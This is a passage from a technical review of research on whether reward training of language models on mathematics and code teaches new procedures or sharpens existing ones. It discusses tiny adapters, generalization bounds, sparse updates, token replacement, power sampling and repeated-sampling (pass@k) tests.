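It is less clear how much the model gained, because the paper gives two figures for its accuracy before training. The text gives 76%, while the main results table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-weight model. If the model started at 76%, reward training with 13 numbers gained 15 points and supervised training gained 7. If it started at 88.2%, reward training gained about 3 points and supervised training lost about 5. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which might come from a difference in prompts or scoring. With either baseline, reward training did better than supervised training for updates of equal size.

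Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six sets of mathematics questions, three of which appear separately here (all scores in %):

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
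| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Averaged over the six, 13 numbers account for 66% of the gain from full training, and 196 numbers account for 87%. These shares are approximate because the first and last rows come from another group's earlier work.

Other models needed larger updates. Full training raised the average score of Qwen's specialised mathematics model from 37.2 to 59.5. Training 196 numbers produced 29% of that gain, training 392 produced 70%, and even training 100,352 produced only four-fifths. On the 3-billion-weight model, training 16 numbers produced 29% of the gain from full training. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five.

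The adapter's 13 numbers occupy 208 bits, which are enough to reconstruct the trained model exactly, given the base model and the fixed random matrices. The training run on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so its rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, one per attempt. The finished adapter could retain at most 0.23% of that.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Two of their findings support this idea. Larger models reached 95% of their best performance with fewer trained parameters, as one would expect if the update selects from existing abilities and larger models have more of them. The Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems, also responded to much smaller updates than Llama did. Neither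 finding directly shows which ability the update selected.

The paper also proposes that supervised training needs larger updates because it must store irrelevant details of the written solutions. However, the supervised runs used solutions the model hadn't written, so the comparison changes both the training method and the source of the text. The paper notes that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

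### Guarantees from short descriptions

A short update also makes it possible to prove that a model has learned something more general than its training answers. Suppose an update takes C bits to describe. There are at most 2ᶜ different updates of that length, and if the number of training problems is much larger than C, it is very unlikely that any of them would do well on all those problems by luck alone. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this reasoning into a lower limit on accuracy:

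accuracy on new problems ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers the researchers sample for each one, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 500,000 problems, 64 answers to each, δ = 0.05 and an update of 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes), the penalty is about 9 percentage points. With an update 500 times as large, the penalty exceeds 200 points, so the guarantee is useless.

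Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary from the group that sponsored the work, states that a useful generalization guarantee with about 500,000 training problems requires an update no larger than a few kilobytes. It puts a rank-1 adapter on a model with 4 billion weights at more than 500 times that size.

Zhu and colleagues met this budget for Qwen3.5-4B in three steps. They first used rewards to train a teacher model with an ordinary rank-64 adapter. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. Finally, they rounded each of the student's trained numbers to one of five values, so that each number takes about 2.3 bits. The students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

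The guarantees were useful in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into SQL, the database query language. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points lower than the student's. A few kilobytes cannot hold memorised answers to half a million problems, so the students must have learned something that applies to unseen problems of the same kind.

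This satisfies one part of the definition of a new algorithm but leaves the other untested. Zhu and colleagues describe the gains as "new capabilities", but their guarantee is about average accuracy and doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems in several hundred attempts. Some of the gain could also come from learning the required answer format. In the SQL task, for instance, the model scored only if it put the query between specified tags. The guarantee also applies only to problems from the same distribution as the training set, and nobody has shown that the updates to much larger models compress as well.

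Training the small adapter directly on rewards, without the teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 points on average. In the theorem, only the length of the finished update counts against the guarantee, so a large adapter can do the search and a small one can store the result. The small student therefore shows how few bits can describe the improvement. Finding that short description can take much more effort, as with the hidden secret in the previous section. Here the search used far more capacity, and the student received a signal on every token.

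### Which weights change

Reinforcement learning leaves many of a model's weights almost unchanged, even when developers allow all of them to change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights changed by no more than 0.00001, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Several of the models had learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers, so not all of these figures describe training with outcome rewards.

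Freezing the weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged appears to make little difference to the result. For two training methods, the researchers identified the weights that had changed, then repeated the training with all the others frozen. Each repeat run produced almost exactly the same weights as the first run, and equal or slightly better test scores. But one can identify the weights that change only after a full training run, so the experiment doesn't show that a smaller network could have found the same solution.

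These sparse updates change few entries, but they are spread through nearly all the matrices, and their average rank is above 99% of the maximum, so a low-rank adapter couldn't reproduce them. A rank-1 adapter typically changes every entry of a matrix, but it changes each row by a multiple of the same vector. Both kinds of update can produce large gains in mathematics. Many different changes to the weights must therefore lead to similar accuracy, so neither the number of changed weights nor the rank of the change measures how much the model learned.

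Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models commonly use a number format called bfloat16, which stores about two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the gradients are dense, but a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears when the computer rounds the result. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a common optimiser moves each weight by roughly 0.000001 per step, so the stored value would change only after about 40 steps in the same direction.

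Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that training is already biased toward changing some weights over others, and that low precision makes this bias more visible. In its experiments, reward training tended to change the weights most involved in a matrix's strongest directions less often than chance would predict. This would be consistent with training that preserves most of the structure learned in pretraining.

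Researchers disagree about how similar the updates from different runs are. In one comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, the weights changed by two runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the weights of different reward-trained models move in different directions, and that most changes are in the middle layers. The findings on overlap and direction could both be right, because two runs can change the same weights in opposite directions. But the studies conflict on where the changes occur, since Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every layer.

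### Replacing a few tokens

Small changes in the weights need not mean small changes in behaviour, so some researchers have compared the text that models write. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then had the base and trained models write answers together. At each step, the researchers compared the tokens to which the two models gave the highest probability, given the text so far. If these differed, they used the trained model's token. Otherwise they sampled the next token from the base model.

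The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the pair reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one based on Llama.

The base model could evidently do most of the writing and calculation once the trained model had steered it. But the trained model's 4% share came to about 250 tokens in an average combined answer of 6,217, and they were chosen for that particular problem. A sentence explaining Euclid's algorithm would take far fewer, so the experiment can't rule out that the borrowed tokens contained a procedure the base model lacked. The borrowed tokens also changed everything that followed, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

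The borrowed tokens look mostly ordinary. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements were paraphrases or other changes of wording, and about 2% were "Wait" or similar pause or opening words. Some replacements introduced a check, for example by following a total with a reminder not to count anything twice. The counts don't show which replacements turned a wrong answer into a right one.

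Further tests separated some of the possible causes:

| Method on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| Same opening, base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| Trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |
| Base model with "Wait" forced by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |

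The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain. One fixed word can't contain a method for solving competition problems, so this part of the improvement is good evidence of selection. The word probably moved the base model towards a style of text in which correct solutions were more common. Later replacements added another 5.2 points. Most of that came from the trained model's particular choices, since using the base model's own top choice at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

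The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points made it perform much worse. Adding the outward signs of careful reasoning was not enough to improve the base model, at least with the simple rules the researchers tried.

Reward training mostly changed the model's behaviour at positions where the base model was already uncertain. A classifier that used only features of the base model's output could identify the tenth of positions where the two models' probabilities differed most. Given one of these positions and one from the rest, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. At such positions, training had to make one of the base model's existing options more likely, which is easier than introducing a new one.

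With 256 attempts per problem, the combined model solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its advantage over the trained model was statistically significant. Choosing one of the two models for each whole answer gave only 61.45%. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful in combinations that it rarely writes on its own. The trained model's pass@k alone may understate the value of what it learned, though this doesn't show that the base model could never have made the same choices.

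### Sampling from a sharpened base model

A more direct test of sharpening is to sharpen the base model without training it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw whole answers from a "power distribution", in which the probability of an answer x is proportional to

p(x)ᵅ

where p(x) is its probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. The method uses no rewards, no training data and no answer checker, so any improvement must come from the base model and the extra computation.

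The power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's choices less random, because a lower temperature sharpens one token at a time without taking account of where each token leads. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same solution, while another has a probability of 0.6 but splits evenly between three solutions, each with a probability of 0.2. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the first opening a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and the second a weight of 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so it favours the first. Lowering the temperature compares 0.4² with 0.6², so it favours the second.

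Nobody can calculate the weights of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random position, rewrites the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours more probable text. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. They report results close to those of GRPO on mathematics problems from MATH500. Their method did better than GRPO on HumanEval, a programming test, but the GRPO model had been trained on mathematics. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster, and reports that it matched or exceeded the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

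If sharpening alone (raising the model's probabilities to a power) matches reward training on some task, the gain from training on that task doesn't require a new procedure. But sharpening helps only if a model's most probable answers tend to be correct, an assumption that *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) states explicitly. When a model usually makes the same mistake, sharpening makes that mistake even more common.

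Zhang and colleagues found much less benefit from power sampling than Karan and Du did. On MATH-500, it improved pass@1 by 2.35 to 3.5 points on three base models, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from their own reward training. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. The two studies used different models and compared them with different reward-trained models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that the close match with GRPO is not a general result.

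Power sampling's failure on AIME doesn't prove that reward training taught the model something new, either. The sampler only approximates the power distribution, and may approximate it poorly for long answers. Power sampling also favours probable answers, whereas reward training favours correct ones. A model may produce a correct procedure once in 200 attempts and a wrong one in most of the others. Reward training can make the correct procedure common, while power sampling would usually make it rarer. The change from reward training would still be sharpening, because the model could already produce the procedure.

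Work on faster samplers gives some support to the token-replacement results. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is uncertain. A few choices at these points can redirect a long answer, whether they come from a trained model or a better sampling method.

### Learning when to reason

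Another explanation is that base models can already check a result or go back to an earlier step, and that they mainly learn when to do so during training. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, and Zhang and colleagues summarise the study's finding in the same way.

Inserting "Wait" at the wrong times lowered accuracy, which is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and the fixed rules may have been bad. Zhang and colleagues propose a better test, which would keep only the reflective words the trained model chose and compare them with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

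Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't settle whether the model has learned a new algorithm. Knowing an algorithm largely means knowing which step to take next. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It then gets all 20 right about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the rate for each decision to 98%, the model succeeds in two-thirds of its attempts. With 50 decisions, the base model's chance would fall to about one in 56 million, and the trained model would still succeed 36% of the time. In a test with 1,024 attempts, the same change at each decision would probably look like sharpening on the 20-decision problem and like a new algorithm on the 50-decision problem.

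### What the size of an update implies

Small updates are good evidence that reward training does not have to build a reasoning system from nothing. An update of 208 bits is too small to store arithmetic, English or a large collection of mathematical methods. If it raises the average score on six benchmarks by about 10 points, nearly everything the model uses to solve the problems must already have been in its weights.

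A 208-bit update can describe a lot to a model that has already learned language. A language model's loss on its training data is typically about one bit per token, so 208 bits could encode roughly 200 tokens of ordinary text, which is more than enough to describe Euclid's algorithm in terms of division and remainders. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers almost certainly can't encode information that efficiently, because each one shifts the weights in a fixed random pattern. Selection of a procedure the model already had is therefore the more natural explanation for these experiments, but the size of the update alone doesn't rule out a new combination of familiar steps.

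The size of the update needed also depends on the task. The model that improved so much when only 13 numbers were trained already solved 64.6% of MATH-500 before that training, and its developers had fine-tuned it to follow instructions. A task on which the base model almost never succeeds might need a much larger update. The experiments show some variation even within mathematics, since the specialised Qwen model gained more from full training and needed more trained numbers to recover the same share of the gain.

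The adapter results also don't limit what longer training can store. If each episode supplies one bit and each weight stores 2 bits, filling even the rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B would take at least 6 million episodes, more than R1-Zero's entire run. A run of a billion episodes could supply over 160 times as many bits as that adapter could hold. Whether a model would use that much capacity depends on how varied its tasks are and how much they require beyond what it already knows. A thousand unrelated tasks could need a thousand separate small updates, even if 26 bytes were enough for each.

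The experiments by Thinking Machines and by Morris and colleagues can't show whether a small update can teach a model a new procedure, because they compare average accuracy and don't report which problems the starting model could already solve with hundreds of attempts. A more informative experiment would begin with a task that the base model fails in all of, say, 1,024 attempts, although it can perform each step separately. Researchers could then train adapters of increasing size to find the smallest one that learns the whole procedure. If a few bytes were enough, the small size of an update would no longer be evidence of sharpening.

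## Repeated-sampling tests of models trained on mathematics and code

If reward training teaches a model a new procedure, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model misses even in hundreds of attempts. In a study first posted in April 2025 and later revised, Yue and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but base models solved more when both had enough attempts. This is good evidence that ordinary reward training on mathematics and code does little to increase coverage, the number of problems a model can solve in repeated attempts. It is weaker evidence that such training teaches no new algorithms, because coverage doesn't measure which procedures a model uses.

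### The crossing curves

The study compared reward-trained models with the models they started from:

| Area | Starting models | Reward training | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
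| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

The training used GRPO or a close variant. The mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while the code models had some fine-tuning first. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. They made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each problem, with the most attempts on small, hard sets such as AIME 2024.

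The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Even Oat-Zero and DAPO, which started with leads of up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, eventually fell behind their base models. Results on code and on problems with images followed the same pattern.

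Two problems are enough to show how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose training makes a model much better at problem A, but nearly eliminates its rare successes on problem B:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Trained model, one attempt | 90% | 0.01% | 45% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Trained model, 256 attempts | 100% | 2.5% | 51.3% |

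The trained model's average pass rate is four times as high, but with 256 attempts it reliably solves only one of the two problems.

Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 in common. The trained model might have used a new procedure on the one problem that only it solved, or the base model might have missed it by chance.

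To follow coverage during training, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on another 821 (all scores in %):

| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
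| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when coverage fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised test pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Much of the drop in coverage therefore came from continuing to train after improvement on new problems had slowed.

Five other algorithms gave similar results. Across all six, pass@1 on the test problems ranged from 23.8% to 28.1% and pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%. Every algorithm's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below that figure, which Yue and colleagues treat as the level ideal sharpening could reach. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved coverage slightly. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model gave a similar pass@1 but a much lower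 pass@128.

The sampling settings may exaggerate the loss of coverage. The researchers used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95%. Suppose a trained model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the program applies the temperature first, as is common, the probabilities become 97.5% and 2.5%, and the cutoff then removes the second token. The model would never produce a solution that begins with that token, however many attempts it made. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its choices were about as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the difference.

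### Perplexity and distillation

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' solutions were already among those the base model would write. For two AIME 2024 problems, they collected 16 answers each from a base model and its trained version. They calculated each answer's perplexity (2 raised to the average number of bits per token) under the base model. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, in the same range as the base model's more probable answers.

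Two problems are a very small sample, and averaging over a whole answer can hide a crucial step that the base model is very unlikely to take. Suppose the base model gives one crucial token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1 in 100,000, so it would almost never write the answer. That token adds 16.6 bits to the answer's total surprisal but only 0.017 bits to the average per token, which raises the perplexity by about 1%.

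Distillation did widen coverage. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by R1, and this model clearly outperformed the base model at every number of attempts tested. This shows that pass@k can detect wider coverage in a model of this size. The result also fits the information accounting, since a teacher's written solutions can contain steps that the student would rarely find. But R1 had learned through reinforcement learning, so some of what the student learned from it may have originally come from rewards.

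### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Yue and colleagues read the successful answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, to find out how often the base models had reached the right number by luck. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them, while the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that were easy to guess. The base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Luck therefore explains few of the base model's successes in these samples, although the AIME sample is tiny.

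Judging whether a solution is valid is also difficult. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct calculates how many of 900 residents own all four items on a list. Its formula is right, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Because one total is subtracted from the other, the two errors cancel and the answer, 73, is correct. A strict judge would reject this solution, but a lenient judge could reasonably accept it as evidence that the model knows the procedure.

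Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky answers account for much of the base models' apparent strength. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as successful only if both its chain of thought (CoT) and its answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained with rewards, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each chain several times.

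The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary Pass@K, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. But the trained model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to its physics questions and free-form answers, which were unlike the training problems.

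The AIME results are some of the best evidence from these tests that a trained model can do something its base model can't in a practical number of attempts. But they come from one pair of models and two sets of 30 problems, and they depend on the judge. If the base model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning 100 times and the judge accepts 2% of such chains, the problem has an 87% chance of being counted as solved. A judge biased toward long, explicit solutions could make the opposite mistake and reject a base model's only valid one. Wen and colleagues read some of the hardest cases themselves and reported results under lenient, majority and strict voting rules, which reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

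They also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts reason correctly, correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The average advantage is therefore 0.9 − 0.26 = 0.64 for attempts with correct reasoning and 0.1 − 0.26 = −0.16 for attempts with faulty reasoning. Training favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The argument assumes that some attempts already reason correctly, so it explains how correct reasoning becomes more common but not how a new procedure first appears.

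Wen and colleagues reproduced the DAPO training and tracked questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. The share of correct answers to these questions rose during training, and the share of those correct answers that had valid reasoning rose more slowly. Learning new procedures would produce this pattern, but the model trained on these same questions, and 64 failures rule out only pass rates above about 5%.

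### Rare procedures and reliable ones

Pass@k gives a model the same credit for solving a problem once in k attempts as for solving it every time, although the difference is large in practice. If a base model uses the right procedure once in 1,000 attempts, someone with a reliable checker can find that success using about 1,000 times the compute of one answer. Without a checker, they wouldn't know which attempt to trust, and taking the most common answer would usually give a wrong one.

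If training made this procedure reliable, whether the change counted as sharpening or as a new algorithm would again depend on the number of attempts in the test. The base model would have a 64% chance of using the procedure at least once in 1,024 attempts, but only a 12% chance in 128. The support argument concerns unlimited attempts, so it doesn't help to choose between the two tests.

A trained model could also learn a new algorithm without solving any additional test problems. Suppose a base model finds greatest common divisors by listing factors, and reward training teaches it Euclid's method. If the test uses only small numbers, both models solve every problem and have the same coverage. The difference would appear only with numbers too large for listing factors. Mathematics benchmarks rarely include a series of increasingly harder versions of the same problem, so measuring coverage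 on them can easily miss a change of method.

Solving a new problem doesn't prove that a model has learned a new algorithm. The model may have memorised a useful fact, or applied a familiar method without making its usual arithmetic mistake. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to read the solutions and test the same procedure on other instances of the problem.

### Narrowing and the training objective

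Net coverage can fall even as a model learns to solve new problems, because it may lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked these gains and losses in Qwen2.5-Math-7B during 20 passes of reward training on the MATH dataset. The model had 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three other benchmarks. Before training, it solved 711 of them and failed the other 265. By the end, it could solve 38 of the 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711.

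Some of these changes are sampling noise. If a model's pass rate on a problem hasn't changed and it succeeds only once across two sets of 256 attempts, there is a 50% chance that the success falls in the second set and looks like a gain. With five successes, the chance that all fall in the second set is 3%. Only three of the 38 final gains had five or more successes, and luck could produce a few of those among nearly a thousand problems. One of the three had at least ten, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000. The losses are better established, since the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

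Yuan and colleagues explain the losses by what training tries to improve. Ordinary reward training raises the average pass rate, so an increase of one percentage point counts equally on every problem. Under pass@k, the value of a small increase depends on the current pass rate p:

d(pass@k)/dp = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

The derivative of pass@16 with respect to a problem's pass rate is 13.8 at a pass rate of 1% but only 0.0005 at 50%. Once a model solves a problem in half its attempts, further training on it barely raises pass@16 but can still make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs of training, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

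Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates this value from eight attempts and uses it to weight each problem. About two-thirds of the weight goes to problems with no successes, and problems with four or more successes receive none. GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. Bayesian Boundary Gating gives each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean, so the model becomes less likely to repeat those wrong answers. A failure on a hard problem carries little information, but moving probability away from common mistakes can make rarer answers more likely.

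The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 for this method and some simpler ones (all scores in %). All four trained models also reduced the weight of successful attempts to 0.3, a technique from earlier work:

| Method | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Successes weighted at 0.3, 20 passes | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
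| Same, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Same, ignoring problems with 6 or more successes in 8 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

A standard policy gradient without any of these changes reached a pass@256 of only 68.7% on OlympiadBench and 72.4% on Minerva. All the methods used the same problems and the same success-or-failure checker, so a shortage of information in the reward can't by itself explain the narrowing, which also depends heavily on how training uses the reward.

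However, these methods mainly preserve coverage. On OlympiadBench and Minerva, the best of them only matched the base model at 256 attempts. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30, and Yuan and colleagues ran each method once. Other researchers have based training objectives directly on pass@k, but Yang Yu argues that it is better as a diagnostic for a lack of exploration than as a training target.

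Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes a related explanation. When the base model rarely solves a problem, most groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the reward usually does not reinforce the rare solution. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and may make that solution even rarer. Zhou's remedy keeps the trained model close to the base model on problems where the base model fails all eight attempts. With this change, pass@256 on Omni-MATH was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

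The mechanism is plausible, but the measurements need independent confirmation. Zhou describes the trained models' results as direct measurements from completed runs, but the pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run are identical to those Yue and colleagues published. The paper's tables also give an average of 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solves but only 201 among all problems, even though the second group includes the first. The study therefore shouldn't count as a separate replication.

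### Contamination and misleading rewards

Most of the mathematics tests start from Qwen models, whose pretraining data may include some of the test problems. A base model that has partly memorized an answer may produce it within a few hundred attempts without being able to solve the problem. This raises the base model's pass@k and makes reward training appear to add less than it did. Memorization can also inflate the improvement at pass@1 if training makes the model recall the answer more reliably.

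Wen and colleagues note that without knowing Qwen2.5's training data, outsiders can't tell whether its quick successes on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 come from ability or memory. AIME 2025 appeared after the model's training cutoff, and the trained model's lead in valid reasoning was especially large there, as one would expect if memory had helped the base model on older problems. But contamination of Qwen can't fully explain the crossing curves, because Yue and colleagues found them with Llama too. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GRPO also lowered pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of only two problems.

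Mao and colleagues sometimes obtained large gains in arithmetic from random rewards, so a higher pass@1 doesn't show that a model learned anything from the checker. Part of such a gain may come from learning how to present an answer. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, which suggests that some of its apparent errors were errors of format. A model rewarded only for correct boxed answers learns the format along with the mathematics. Researchers who claim that training produced a new ability should therefore include a run with random rewards and score the base model by a rule that doesn't penalise its formatting.

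Comparing familiar and unfamiliar problems can help separate memory from reasoning. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that a reward-trained model with 7 billion weights scored 74.27% on unseen GSM8K problems and 66.56% on MetaMath problems it had already seen. Memorised answers alone would be unlikely to produce this result, but the two sets differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't show how much memory contributed. Reward training's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was much smaller in a model with 32 billion weights. *LUMOS* interprets this to mean that reward training gives small models new abilities and makes large ones sample more efficiently. The smaller advantage is only indirect evidence for that, because it doesn't show what the base model could do with many attempts.

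### Later replications

The crossing curves also appear in newer work. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) tested two base models with three training runs each and found that GRPO led at small numbers of attempts, but the base model matched or overtook it as the number rose to 256. The paper proposes a training variant intended to keep more of the base model's coverage. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal activity and concludes that reward training changes the final distribution of outputs, not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is consistent with sharpening, but a model could learn a new way to combine arithmetic steps without representing errors differently.

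Verma (2026) reports a much smaller replication in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs. Verma trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps and tested it on 30 mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The starting model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The starting model already had a thinking mode, so it had been through earlier post-training that might have included the same kinds of reasoning.

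The ten problems that the base model failed remained unsolved after training, which Verma considers the clearest sign of sharpening. However, the base model made only 64 attempts at each problem, so it might still solve any of them up to about 5% of the time. Verma calls the result decisive for this setup but not universal, and cancelled a longer training run because of it. That run would have been informative, because *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can widen coverage.

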